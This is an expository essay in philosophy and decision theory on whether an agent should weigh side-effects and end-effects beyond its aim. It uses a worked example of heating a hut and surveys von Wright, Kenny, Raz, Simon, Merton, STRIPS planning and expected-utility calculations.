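# Side-effects and end-effects in choosing an action: should consequences beyond the aim count?

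## An aim, its side-effects and its end-effects

An agent that acts to satisfy a desire also changes things the desire was not about. Some of these changes come from the means the agent uses. Others result from satisfying the desire, and would have followed whatever means the agent used. Philosophers of action, moral philosophers and decision theorists (who study how to choose when the outcome is uncertain) have all studied whether an agent should consider such effects when choosing what to do, but they have not agreed on an answer.

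The agent has desires, beliefs about what its actions would bring about, and more than one action open to it. Philosophers call roughly this picture the standard story of action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, Donald Davidson held that we explain an action by citing a desire for some end and a belief about how the action would achieve it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Some critics want to add intentions separately, since wanting clean teeth and knowing that dentists clean them isn't enough to make someone go to the dentist. Others deny that an agent's reasons cause the action. Even so, Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, finds that the basic idea that actions, desires and beliefs about means interact has largely survived the criticism. The agent doesn't have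 to be a person. *Agency from a causal perspective* counts bacteria, football teams and governments as goal-directed agents.

One example will serve throughout. Someone arrives at a cold hut in the evening and wants it warm that night. They can light a wood stove, whose smoke drifts into a neighbour's house, run an electric heater, which costs money, or leave the hut cold. There may also be a wasps' nest in the wall, and if there is, the wasps will wake when the hut gets warm.

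### The terms

The warm hut is the *aim*, the state of affairs that the person acts to bring about. Lighting the stove is a *means*, an action or intermediate result that an agent chooses because it expects this to lead to the aim. The smoke is a *side-effect*, an effect of the means that is neither the aim nor a step towards it. The warmth wakes the wasps, and would wake them whatever its source. There is no standard word for this kind of effect, so this report uses *end-effect* for any effect, near or remote, of the aim's being achieved, whichever means achieved it.

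A result counts as an aim because of its part in the agent's choice, which need not match its importance. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey remarks that people at work do not ordinarily think about how the work keeps them and their families alive, though few of its results matter more. Dewey also insists that an achieved aim has effects of its own. A sailor aims for a port, and reaching it ends one activity and begins the next. On this view, every end is a point at which the agent has to redirect its activity, and none is a final stop.

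An end-effect must be distinct from the aim, not just the aim under another description. In *Good and Action*, a chapter of the Gifford Lectures that became *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes the result of an action from its consequences. The result of opening a window is that the window is open, and unless it is open nobody has opened it. That the room cools down is a consequence, which comes about through natural causes. Similarly, that the hut is no longer cold is not an end-effect of its being warm, because it is the same fact. The wasps' waking is an end-effect because it is a separate event. What counts as an end-effect therefore depends on how widely the agent frames the aim. If the person wants a comfortable night, the wasps' waking is a way of failing to achieve the aim rather than an effect of achieving it.

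The term "side-effect" also has two senses, as Enoch (2006) points out in *Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond*. It can cover every effect that is neither an end nor a means, or only those effects that play no part in moving the agent to act. Enoch prefers the narrower sense, because some unintended effects help to explain a choice. For example, someone who needs a car to drive to work buys one partly because it is cheap. The low price is neither an end nor a means, since it does not get the buyer to work, but the buyer would not have bought the car at a much higher price. Following the moral philosopher Frances Kamm, Enoch calls the low price a condition of the action. The wider sense suits the present question better. Under the narrower sense, the smoke would stop being a side-effect once an agent began to take it into account, so there would hardly be a question of whether side-effects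 should influence a decision.

The remaining terms describe what goes on in the agent's mind. A *causal belief* is a belief about what an action would bring about, and how probably. A *foreseen effect* is one that the agent expects, with some probability, when it decides. An *intended effect* is one that the agent acts in order to produce, either as its aim or as a means to it. An agent foresees every effect it intends, but it can also foresee effects it doesn't intend. Von Wright gives the example of a person who opens a window to hear the birds, knowing that the room will cool. In Davidson's best-known example, someone flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, so that effect is unforeseen. If the light was the aim, alerting the burglar is an end-effect, because lighting the room with a candle would have alerted the burglar too.

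A formal treatment can easily lose these distinctions. *Pro-attitudes*, part of a survey of theories of agents in computer science, describes an approach that represents an agent's goals by the possible worlds in which it achieves them. Whatever follows logically from a goal holds in all of those worlds, so the approach treats it as a goal too. If going to the dentist necessarily involves pain, a patient whose goal is to go would also have the goal of suffering pain. Computer scientists call this the side effect problem, and it is a reason to define an aim by what the agent acts for rather than by everything that comes with it.

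### Different remedies

Suppose an agent dislikes what comes along with its aim. What can it do? deLespinasse (2008), in *Basic Political Concepts*, offers a compact scheme, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong republished in *The elements of ad hoc rational action* (2016):

A → X + Y

Action A produces goal X plus side effects Y. The circumstances of the action also matter, but they are fixed at the moment of choice, so deLespinasse leaves them out at first. Y includes everything the action causes besides the goal, so it would cover both the smoke and the wasps. However, the options deLespinasse then lists do not work equally well on both.

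One remedy is to find a different action that reaches the same goal with other side-effects. When Andrew Jackson became president of the United States, he inherited a Postmaster General, John McLean, who disapproved of handing out post office jobs as political rewards. Firing McLean would have hurt Jackson politically, so he appointed McLean to the Supreme Court instead. This remedy suits side-effects because they come from the means. In the hut, the person can switch on the electric heater, which spares the neighbour the smoke but adds a smaller side-effect, the electricity bill. The wasps still wake, because the warmth wakes them whichever heater produces it. A less reliable heater would wake them less often, but only because it would warm the hut less often.

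A second option is to change the goal. Pedro II of Brazil wanted to end slavery, but the monarchy relied heavily on the slaveholders' support. In deLespinasse's telling he settled for less: he bought and freed some slaves, banned further imports and made the children of slaves free at birth. His daughter Isabel, a convinced abolitionist, pursued full abolition while she was regent, and the monarchy fell the following year. The danger to the throne looks much more like an end-effect than the side effect deLespinasse takes it for, because any route to full abolition, however skilful, would have taken the slaveholders' slaves from them. In the hut, the corresponding change is to aim at a warm bed, with blankets and a hot-water bottle, and leave the wall cold. The most extreme change is to give up the goal altogether.

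The agent can also take a second action that cancels the unwanted part of Y. deLespinasse's example is a man who empties his bank account to buy a Cadillac and then puts his wife to work to refill it. deLespinasse does not count this as a separate option, because the two actions together make up one compound action, and finding another action was already on the list. Merging the two options is harmless for side-effects, but for end-effects it hides a practical difference. Swapping one heater for another leaves the link between warmth and wasps intact, while sealing the nest off from the room breaks it. Where there is time, an agent can do such work in advance, by improving the circumstances in which it will act later. deLespinasse suggests that President Taft may have done this in 1910, when he made the ageing Edward Douglass White Chief Justice and so preserved the chance of an early vacancy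 in a post he wanted for himself. An owner who clears the walls of the hut before the season starts is also preparing in this way.

If none of this is possible, an agent who prefers X + Y to having neither can still act and regret Y, as Henry IV of France did when he judged that Paris was worth a mass. An agent can often avoid a side-effect by finding a better means, but has to deal with an end-effect by changing the aim, countering the result or accepting it. Von Wright does not think acceptance is always morally open. He separates harm that follows whatever an agent does from harm that is unavoidable only if the agent is to reach a particular end, and holds that harm of the second kind is never morally excusable when it falls on others.

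Von Wright also comes closest to naming the total of an end's unwanted effects. Elsewhere in the Gifford Lectures he calls a thing wanted in itself if a person would rather have it than not, ignoring both what it takes to get it and what would follow from having it. He then defines the *price* of an end as the sum of the unwanted things causally connected with attaining it, explicitly including what one suffers from having got it as well as what one endures to get it. A man may think an end well worth his trouble and discover years later that it damaged his health. Read strictly, the definition fits end-effects better than side-effects, because it covers prerequisites and consequences of the end, and smoke is neither of these for a warm hut. But von Wright plainly does not mean to leave side-effects out, since he notes that one way of doing something can be better than another because it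 lacks certain unwanted side-effects.

For von Wright, whether an end X is worth pursuing depends on how X, together with everything causally tied to getting it, compares with the absence of X, together with everything causally tied to that absence. He is more careful here than deLespinasse, who compares X + Y with having neither X nor Y, as though declining to act had no effects of its own. Leaving the heating off on a cold night, for example, may let the pipes freeze. Any statement about what an action changed presupposes a baseline, the course of events with which one compares it, and that baseline usually includes effects of not acting.

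Moral philosophers have drawn a similar distinction for a different purpose. Kamm asks when it is permissible to harm bystanders for the sake of a greater good. Woollard (2008) reports in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability* that, on Kamm's theory, harm caused by the greater good itself may be permissible where harm caused directly by the means is not. The distinction can be hard to apply. If someone turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and nothing else threatens the five, their safety consists simply in the trolley's having been turned, so the means and the good are hard to tell apart. Woollard suspects that many readers will lack clear intuitions about Kamm's finer distinctions. The difference in remedies depends only on whether an effect results from the means or from the aim, not on those intuitions.

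### Putting numbers on the hut

Comparing the person's options requires probabilities and values. A probability is a number from 0 to 1, used here to measure how confident the person is that something will happen. The value of an outcome is its *utility*, a number for how strongly the person prefers it to the alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, and the preferences need not be selfish. The smoke can therefore have negative utility just because the person cares what happens to the neighbour.

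| | Wood stove | Electric heater | Leave the hut cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hut gets warm | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Aim: a warm hut tonight | +10 | +10 | not achieved |
| Side-effect, certain | smoke at the neighbour's, −4 | cost of electricity, −1 | none |
| End-effect, if the hut gets warm and there is a nest (probability 0.3) | wasps wake, −20 | wasps wake, −20 | none |

Leaving the hut cold is the baseline and scores 0. The smoke and the bill come even if the hut doesn't warm up. Whether there is a nest doesn't depend on which heater the person picks or whether it works.

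*Expected utility* combines the two kinds of number. One multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, given that action, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here o stands for an outcome, U(o) for its utility and P_A(o) for its probability if the agent does A. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10 to the walker, staying dry with one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has an expected utility of 5, so taking it is the better choice.

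The advice depends on the sizes of the numbers, not just their order. If the same three outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2, leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice is reversed even though the outcomes rank in the same order. The size of the −20 attached to the wasps matters in the same way.

The formula doesn't specify how much of the world an outcome has to include. An agent could describe its outcomes only as "warm" and "cold", or it could add the neighbour, the bill and the wasps, and it could maximise expected utility either way. There are four main views about what belongs in the decision: that achieving the aim is enough, that an agent should weigh every effect it foresees, that intended effects count differently from merely foreseen ones, and that an agent should limit its effects on everything outside its aim. They differ over how causal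 beliefs settle which effects an action has, how far to trace consequences before acting, and what to do about consequences nobody can foresee.

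## The view that achieving the aim is enough

On the simplest of the four views, an agent may take any action it believes will achieve its aim. The person at the hut wants it warm and believes the wood stove will warm it, so they may light the stove. Where several actions might work, the natural extension is to pick the most reliable, which here is again the stove. The person foresees the smoke, the bill and perhaps the wasps, but on this view these have no bearing on the choice.

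Few philosophers would say that achieving the aim is enough for every choice. But this view matches how people usually explain their actions ("I lit the stove because I was cold"), and it saves a lot of thought. Similar views also appear in careful work on practical reasoning, in computer planning and in the theory of authority.

### Von Wright's practical syllogism

The hut example comes from *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, another chapter of von Wright's Gifford Lectures, in which he imagines a man thinking about how to make an empty hut habitable. The man wants to live in the hut. He can't unless he heats it. Therefore he must heat it. Von Wright calls this a *practical syllogism*. Its first premise reports a want, and its second states a fact about nature that would be true even if nobody wanted the hut. Together they produce what he calls a practical necessity. It resembles a command, except that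 nobody gave it and the only penalty for ignoring it is that the hut stays cold.

It is less obvious what kind of thing the conclusion is. Von Wright describes a man walking to the station who looks at his watch, realises that he will be late unless he runs, since there is no taxi in sight, and starts to run. Von Wright decides that the conclusion is the man's setting himself to run. The man's only insight is that he will be late unless he runs, and that is the second premise, so it can't also be the conclusion. Nor is the conclusion quite the running itself, since a man who had a stroke after a hundred yards would already have drawn it.

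Von Wright also holds that the argument is logically conclusive. Suppose the man sees that he will be late unless he runs, and that running gives him a good chance of being on time, but he doesn't hurry, perhaps because he finds running undignified. Von Wright says the man has changed his aim. He would still be pleased if a god carried him to the station, but he no longer wants to be there as an end of his own action. If the words are used this way, nobody can want an end, see what it requires and fail to set about doing it.

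This protects the syllogism, but it gives little support to the view that an agent may ignore other effects. The man who would rather be late than run weighed an unwanted side-effect of running while deciding whether to keep his aim, before the syllogism applied. An agent that still has its aim after such weighing can go straight from the aim to the action, but the argument doesn't show that the agent may skip the weighing. Von Wright's own account of the price of an end suggests that he would not have wanted the agent to skip it.

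The syllogism also covers fewer choices than it seems to. Von Wright distinguishes a *productive means*, which brings the end about, from a *necessary means*, without which the end does not come about. His second premise concerns necessary means. Heating the hut is necessary to make it warm, but lighting the stove is not, because the electric heater might work instead. The syllogism therefore takes the person only as far as "I must heat the hut". Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, thinks that this misses something important. In an example that goes back to Aristotle, a doctor who wants to heal a patient rubs him, believing that rubbing would warm him, that warming him would balance his humours and that balancing them would heal him. To fit von Wright's pattern, rubbing would have to be the only way of warming a patient, which it surely isn't. Choosing between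 alternative means is most of what such reasoning is for. *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) accordingly lets a means justify the conclusion by being necessary, the best available or good enough.

Spielthenner (2008), in *Instrumental Reasoning Reconsidered*, finds a more basic fault. The premises state what will happen if the man does not heat the hut, but not what will happen if he does. The argument looks sound only because readers assume that heating will make the hut habitable and that this is better than anything else he could bring about. In Spielthenner's own example, two mountaineers can reach a peak only by the eastern route. If they want most to stand on the peak, and the eastern route will get them there, they must take it. But if a southern route leads to a mountain lake they would like to see even more, they must not take the eastern route, although it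 is still the only way to the peak. If they like the peak and the lake equally, they may take either route. An action that is necessary for something one wants can therefore be required, ruled out or optional, and only a comparison of outcomes can settle which.

### The goal test in planning programs

Early planning programs chose means by testing only whether they achieved the aim. Thomason gives the example of an agent that has to get to the airport. The agent has a set of available actions, and it knows what each one requires and changes, as well as the relevant facts about its present situation. In the simplest form of the problem, it has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which it is at the airport.

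The best-known early program of this kind is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. It planned for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A programmer describes each action by listing its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. STRIPS then searches for a sequence of actions after which the goal description is true. Checking whether that description is true is called the *goal test*, and any plan that passes it counts as a solution.

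The hut example is easy to write in this form. Lighting the stove requires firewood, makes "the hut is warm" and "there is smoke at the neighbour's" true, and makes "there is firewood" false. Switching on the heater makes "the hut is warm" and "there is a bill to pay" true. If the goal is "the hut is warm", both plans achieve it. The program's description of the final state under the first plan includes the smoke at the neighbour's, so the smoke is foreseen, but it makes no difference to whether the plan is accepted.

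The wasps are a different case because STRIPS treats any fact that an action's description doesn't mention as unchanged. Unless the programmer has written that warmth wakes wasps, the predicted final state contains a warm hut and sleeping wasps. The program would then get the end-effect wrong even before applying the goal test, which would ignore it. Later planners rely on fewer such assumptions, as Thomason notes, and many of them rank plans by cost, which already goes beyond checking whether a plan achieves the aim. A programmer can also put "no smoke at the neighbour's" into the goal. The test then works as intended, but only because somebody outside the program has decided that the side-effect matters.

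### Leaving consequences out on principle

So far the view has ignored other effects without giving a reason for doing so. Two well-known ideas supply reasons of quite different kinds.

The sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), classified actions by what guides them. He called an action *value-rational* if the agent performs it out of a conscious belief that acting in this way is valuable in itself, whatever the prospects of success. Someone may keep faith with a friend, answer a religious call or defend their honour for this reason. In instrumentally rational action, by contrast, the agent weighs ends, means and secondary results against each other. Weber was describing value-rational action, not recommending it. He observed that it always looks irrational from the instrumental standpoint, and that it looks more irrational the more absolute the value is, because the agent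 then thinks less about the action's consequences.

Value-rational action supports the view in an unusual way. The agent's aim is to act in a certain way, so the action achieves the aim just by taking place. There is no separate means, and everything the action causes is an end-effect. A person who tells the truth because truthfulness matters in itself has succeeded once they have spoken, whether or not anybody believes them. This makes sense of some conduct that people admire, but it doesn't help with the hut, because people light stoves for a further purpose.

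In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that besides ordinary reasons for and against an action, there are reasons about which reasons to act on. An *exclusionary reason* is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even if they are good ones. In one of his examples, an officer orders a soldier to requisition a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier strong arguments for disobeying. The soldier replies that the friend may well be right, but that an order means it isn't for him to decide on the merits. In another example, a man has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. An expensive school would force the father to stay in his job and give up the book he wants to write. Giving up the book would be a real loss and a foreseen side-effect of paying the fees, but he has promised to leave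 it out of the decision.

An exclusionary reason stops the considerations it excludes from counting, rather than outweighing them. Asarnow, in *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning*, suggests that Raz's second-order reasons work by *undercutting*, and illustrates the term with testimony. If one witness reports that something happened and a second reports that it didn't, their reports weigh against each other. If the second instead reports that the first has no idea what happened, the first report stops counting. The soldier's order affects his friend's arguments in the second way. The weight of the excluded considerations therefore doesn't matter, provided they fall within the scope of the exclusion. That scope is limited, and Raz's soldier accepts that he ought to refuse an order to commit an atrocity.

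This is a good reason for an agent to leave certain effects out of a decision, but it comes from the order or the promise rather than from the aim. Someone alone at a cold hut, with no instructions to follow, has no such reason to ignore the smoke.

### What a second want does

Anthony Kenny's work on practical inference shows most clearly where the aim-only view fails. Kenny wanted a logic in which an agent could reason to a means that was sufficient but not necessary. Small (2022) explains in *The Practicality of Practical Inference* that Kenny started from the purpose of the rules. Rules for ordinary reasoning preserve truth, so that nobody passes from a true statement to a false one. Rules for practical reasoning should likewise preserve *satisfactoriness*, so that nobody passes from a plan that satisfies their desires to one that doesn't.

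The resulting logic is ordinary logic run backwards. Hugging Fred entails hugging someone, so a person who wants to hug someone may conclude "let me hug Fred". Beliefs can help to make the connection. If G is what the agent wants, K is everything it believes about the situation and P is a plan, the rule is:

from the want G and the beliefs K, infer the plan P whenever P and K together entail G

To apply the rule to the hut, suppose for now that the stove and the heater always work. Lighting the stove, together with the belief that the stove warms the hut, entails that the hut will be warm. The plan to light the stove therefore follows, and so does the plan to switch on the heater. The rule is the goal test restated as a rule of inference.

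If the person also wants the neighbour's air to stay clean (H), the plan has to satisfy both wants, so P and K must entail both G and H. Lighting the stove no longer qualifies, because the person believes that its smoke reaches the neighbour. Adding the second want removes the conclusion, even though the person still wants a warm hut and none of their earlier beliefs has turned out to be false.

Practical reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises may not follow once others are added. A valid deduction, by contrast, remains valid whatever one adds to its premises. Peter Geach discussed this feature of practical reasoning in a short reply to Kenny, which *Analysis* printed directly after Kenny's article in 1966. Spielthenner, who cites Geach as an early source for the point, gives the example of a traveller who wants to fly to Paris, compares two airlines,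 and concludes that they should take the cheaper one. The traveller then learns that a third airline charges even less. The original premises are all still true, but the conclusion no longer follows.

An obvious reply is to put every want into the premises at the start, so that none has to be added later. Kenny thought this hopeless, because a goal stated completely enough to rule out all later objections could hardly be specific enough for anyone to act on. The agent has to reason from only some of its wants, and the conclusion holds relative to those.

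Side-effects and end-effects also have different remedies under Kenny's rule. If the person adds a want for clean air, the rule still yields a plan, which is to use the electric heater. If they instead add a want that the wasps stay asleep, and believe there is a nest, the rule yields no plan unless they can first seal off the nest.

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) shaped much of this debate, had other objections to Kenny's logic, which Small sets out. It leaves out inferences to means that are merely necessary, although these seem just as legitimate. She also thought it superfluous, since it uses the same connections between propositions as ordinary reasoning, only in the opposite direction. The most relevant objection here is that the logic allows arbitrary additions. "The hut is warm and the neighbour's house is on fire" entails "the hut is warm", so someone who wants a warm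 hut may infer a plan to warm the hut and burn down the neighbour's house. Judged by the aim alone, the plan is faultless, because the hut does get warm.

Kenny came to agree that something was missing. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), he admitted that without a further logic for describing actions he had only "a wish-fulfilment logic ensnaring Midases and useful only to fairy godmothers" (quoted in *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference*, 2004). King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got his wish and could no longer eat. This was an end-effect, a consequence of the wish coming true, so granting it in a different way would not have prevented it.

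Asarnow describes someone in a bar who wants to look sophisticated and correctly believes that drinking from the glass in front of them will have that effect. The glass contains petrol. Asarnow holds that the person has no reason at all to drink, because the fact that the glass contains petrol defeats their reasoning, just as seeing a black swan defeats the conclusion that all swans are white. Some philosophers would say instead that the person has a reason to drink and a far stronger one not to. On either view, the aim and the correct belief about how to achieve it don't justify drinking.

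A defender of the view can make a weaker claim, that an aim and a belief about how to achieve it supply a reason for acting. Anscombe held that showing how an action would achieve an end gives an agent grounds for the action even where those grounds do not require it. In her best-known example, a man over sixty knows that vitamin X is good for men of his age and that pigs' tripe is full of it, sees some tripe, and takes some. Small points out several things that could count against taking it: the man might be a vegetarian or simply full, tripe is high in cholesterol, and this helping may belong to somebody else. These possibilities cast doubt on the step from "this would serve my aim" to "this is the thing to do", but they do not show that the man wasn't reasoning. The weaker claim is therefore plausible, but the agent also needs a way of combining that reason with any others.

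### Adding the reasons against

Bench-Capon and Prakken work out one such way in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, a paper in computer argumentation, which represents reasoning as a set of arguments that can attack and defeat each other. They treat the practical syllogism as an argument that holds unless somebody raises a good objection to it. Objections can come from sixteen critical questions listed in Katie Atkinson's doctoral thesis. Some concern the agent's causal beliefs, such as whether the action has the stated consequences. Others ask whether there is another way to reach the same goal. Three are about side-effects: whether the action has one that harms the value behind the goal, whether it has one that harms some other value, and whether it promotes a further value.

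To answer the last three, Bench-Capon and Prakken use two forms of the syllogism. In words, they are:

- *Positive:* the agent desires p, and doing a in the present circumstances would bring about p. This is a reason to desire doing a.
- *Negative:* the agent desires p, and doing a in the present circumstances would prevent p. This is a reason not to desire doing a.

Side-effects enter the system through the negative form, and only when they bear on the agent's own goals. For example, the smoke is a reason against lighting the stove only if the person at the hut wants the neighbour to have clean air.

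There may be several reasons for an action and several against it. Bench-Capon and Prakken therefore combine all the reasons for it into one argument and all the reasons against it into another, a step they call *accrual*. No smaller selection of those reasons then counts as an argument, so an agent can't justify lighting the stove by citing only the reasons it likes. The agent's ranking of the values that each action promotes or harms determines which combined argument wins.

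Their worked example is a judge who has to punish an offender. The judge also wants to deter the public from crime, to protect society and to rehabilitate the offender, and believes the following about the three available sentences:

| Sentence | Goals it achieves | Goals it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | punishment, deterrence, protection of society | rehabilitation |
| Fine | punishment, deterrence | none |
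| Community service | punishment, rehabilitation | deterrence |

The argument against prison is that it prevents rehabilitation, and the argument against community service is that people don't fear it. But the question is how best to punish the offender, so punishment takes priority over any combination of the other goals. The argument for each of these sentences therefore outweighs the argument against it, and all three possible sentences remain open.

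The judge then has to compare the sentences with each other. Suppose that rehabilitation matters more to this judge than deterrence and protection combined. Community service is then better than prison. To choose between community service and the fine, the judge has to decide whether rehabilitating the offender with some loss of deterrence is better than deterring the public with no effect on rehabilitation. The answer is community service if it is better and the fine if it is worse. If the judge has no preference, the system rules out neither, and the judge must choose on some other basis. Causal beliefs can still change the result. If community service rehabilitates only motivated offenders, an argument that this offender isn't motivated removes the reason for choosing it.

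All three sentences punish the offender, so they are equally good by the standard of the aim alone. The repaired inference can distinguish between them, and it also produces a justification that the judge could give in court. However, it handles side-effects but not end-effects. Bench-Capon and Prakken assume that the decision to pursue the goal has already been made, which is why they let punishment override everything else. An effect of punishing the offender at all, such as distress to the offender's children at seeing a parent punished, can therefore never change the outcome, because it would count equally against all three sentences and punishment would outrank it each time. For the same reason, the wasps would drop out of a choice between equally reliable heaters.

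Bench-Capon and Prakken also point out a gap in their own method. It finds the best way to achieve one chosen goal, not the best set of actions for the situation as a whole. Once it has selected community service, it disregards the arguments for the other sentences, even if the judge could usefully combine community service with a fine.

### Where the other wants go

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that a single goal often doesn't deserve this privileged position. An acceptable course of action usually has to meet a set of requirements, and which one people call the goal is largely arbitrary. Simon's example is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. One can describe this as pursuing low cost within nutritional limits or, just as naturally, as pursuing good nutrition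 at a reasonable price.

In the same way, the person at the hut might be trying to get warm without spending much or troubling the neighbour, or trying to spend as little as possible while still having a tolerable night. If Simon is right, "achieving the aim is enough" means that meeting one requirement is enough, and there is no reason to believe that. Warming the hut was only one of the person's requirements for a plan. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) similarly concludes that a plan should satisfy at least some of the agent's important ends, be compatible with others, and rule out as few as possible. This is why even an inference to a necessary means is defeasible.

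The distinction between an aim and a constraint still has some use. Simon noted that a requirement can either guide the search for possible actions or test the actions that the search finds. A person in a cold hut looks for a heater. The requirement that no smoke reach the neighbour would not have prompted a search, because doing nothing already satisfies it. An aim typically describes something that the baseline lacks, while many constraints describe something that the baseline has and an action might spoil. This explains why aims come to mind first and why constraints are easy to forget, since an agent may not notice that it wants clean air for the neighbour until there is smoke.

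In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton described how people overlook effects beyond their aim. Besides ignorance and error, his reasons for unanticipated results include the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which an agent cares so much about the immediate results it foresees that it never considers the act's further or other results. Merton thought such an agent may analyse its means carefully rather than act on impulse, but the strength of its interest keeps the analysis narrow. Irrigation schemes, for example, can raise yields in the short term but leave salt in the soil, which lowers them later.

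Merton treated basic values as a separate reason why agents don't consider further results. The agent feels that its values require the action, much as in Weber's value-rational action. Merton's example, which draws on Weber's work, is the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial. Believers fully achieved their aim of working hard and spending little, so they accumulated wealth, and this end-effect gradually undermined their self-denial.

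Merton's essay is a classification with illustrations, so it doesn't show how often absorption in an aim is to blame. But it does reveal a practical weakness in the tempting compromise that an agent may act on its aim alone until another want comes up. In Kenny's logic, the second want defeats the plan only once someone has included it among the premises, and an agent intent on its aim is the least likely to include it.

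### When somebody else has checked

The view is more plausible when someone other than the agent has also considered the consequences. Raz's soldier can leave the merits of taking the van to his officer because, if the army is working properly, the officer has considered them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz included this idea in his account of legitimate authority. An authority should base its directives on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs, and those people should normally do better by following the directives than by weighing the reasons themselves. The officer's order then already reflects the merits, so a soldier who weighed them again would be counting them twice, probably with less information than the officer had.

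In much of ordinary life, people can attend only to their aim because someone else has already dealt with other concerns. A guest who rents the hut from a careful owner can switch on the heater without thinking about the wasps, since the owner cleared the walls before the season. The judge can choose among three sentences without asking whether the state should punish crime, because a legislature has settled that. Even the goal test in STRIPS did little harm where Fikes and Nilsson used it, because their robot pushed boxes around a few rooms that researchers had prepared for it, with no neighbours and nothing hidden in the walls.

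How far the agent can rely on such a check depends on what it covered. The owner looked for nests in spring and made sure that the heater was safe for normal use. A guest who hears buzzing behind the boards in August knows something that the owner did not, and can no longer assume that anybody has taken it into account. The owner's check also does not cover the wood stove if the owner has told guests not to use it. The agent can rely only on its own foresight for effects that nobody has checked.

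## The view that every foreseen effect should be weighed

On the second view, when nobody else has checked what an action will do, the agent gives each effect it foresees a good or bad value, scales that value down if the effect is uncertain, and picks the action with the best total. The aim counts as one effect among the others. The person started thinking about stoves because they wanted a warm hut, but warmth gets no extra weight for that reason when they choose.

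Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English translation of the first part of *Economy and Society*, calls an agent who decides in this way *zweckrational*. This agent compares one means with another, such as the stove with the heater, the end with the other results of a given means, such as the warmth with the smoke, and possible ends with each other. The usual translation, "instrumentally rational", can mislead because it suggests someone looking for an efficient route to a fixed end. Talcott Parsons, who edited the translation, explains in *Weber's Methodology of Social Science* that Weber's agent has several values and limits how far it pursues each one according to how much of the others it would have to sacrifice.

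Utilitarian philosophers, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce, had already recommended this kind of weighing. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham told anyone judging an act to add up the pleasures and pains it first produces for one person, add the later ones that follow from these, and then do the same for everyone else affected. He didn't expect people to go through all this before every judgement. He distinguished first from later effects only by their order, so the smoke and the wasps count in the same way. Henry Sidgwick added in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people are responsible for bad consequences they foresaw even if they didn't want them, which is partly why he counted foreseen effects as intended.

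### Expected utility over whole outcomes

The expected-utility formula does this weighing, and decision theorists write it in more than one way. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage separated the *state* of the world, which the agent doesn't control, from the *consequence*, which is whatever happens to the agent if it does a certain thing in that state. The expected utility of an action A is then:

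EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(A(s))

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and U(A(s)) is the utility of everything that A leads to in that state. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and suspects that the sixth is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five. If the egg is good, Savage writes the consequence as a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash. Washing the saucer is a side-effect, and it is as much a part of the consequence as the omelette.

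In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the separation between states and consequences. He kept the formula from the umbrella example, reading P_A(o) as the probability of outcome o given that the agent does A. His version and Savage's can give different answers when an action is a sign of an outcome without causing it. That problem concerns causal beliefs, and the two versions give the same answers for the hut. The next table adds the effects one kind at a time, using the earlier numbers.

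| What the person counts | Wood stove | Electric heater | Leave the hut cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim alone | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0 |
| The aim and the side-effects | 9 − 4 = 5 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 0 |
| The aim, the side-effects and the end-effect | 5 − (0.9 × 0.3 × 20) = −0.4 | 6 − (0.7 × 0.3 × 20) = 1.8 | 0 |

Judged by the aim alone, the stove is the best option because it is more reliable than the heater. The harm from the smoke outweighs this advantage, so counting it puts the heater first. If the wasps are counted too, the heater still ranks first, but the stove ranks below leaving the hut cold, so someone without a heater should leave it cold.

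The formula gives equal weight to a side-effect and an end-effect of equal value and probability. The heater loses 4.2 points because there is a 0.21 probability of an event that the person values at −20. It would lose the same 4.2 points if it were equally likely to blow the neighbour's fuses and the person minded that just as much, even though blown fuses would be a side-effect.

They still behave differently when the numbers change. The wasps lower the stove's score by 5.4 points and the heater's by only 4.2, because a more reliable means is more likely to bring about whatever follows from achieving the aim. Jeffrey's theory captures this by valuing any state of affairs as an average over the ways it might come about. A warm hut is worth 10 if the wasps sleep and −10 if they wake, so with a 0.3 probability of a nest it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. The person values the warmth in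 itself at 10 but should pay for it as if it were worth 4. If they thought a nest more likely than not, a warm hut would be worth less than a cold one, and finding a cleaner or cheaper heater would not help. The heater stops being worthwhile somewhat earlier, at a probability of about 0.43, because the person also has to pay the bill.

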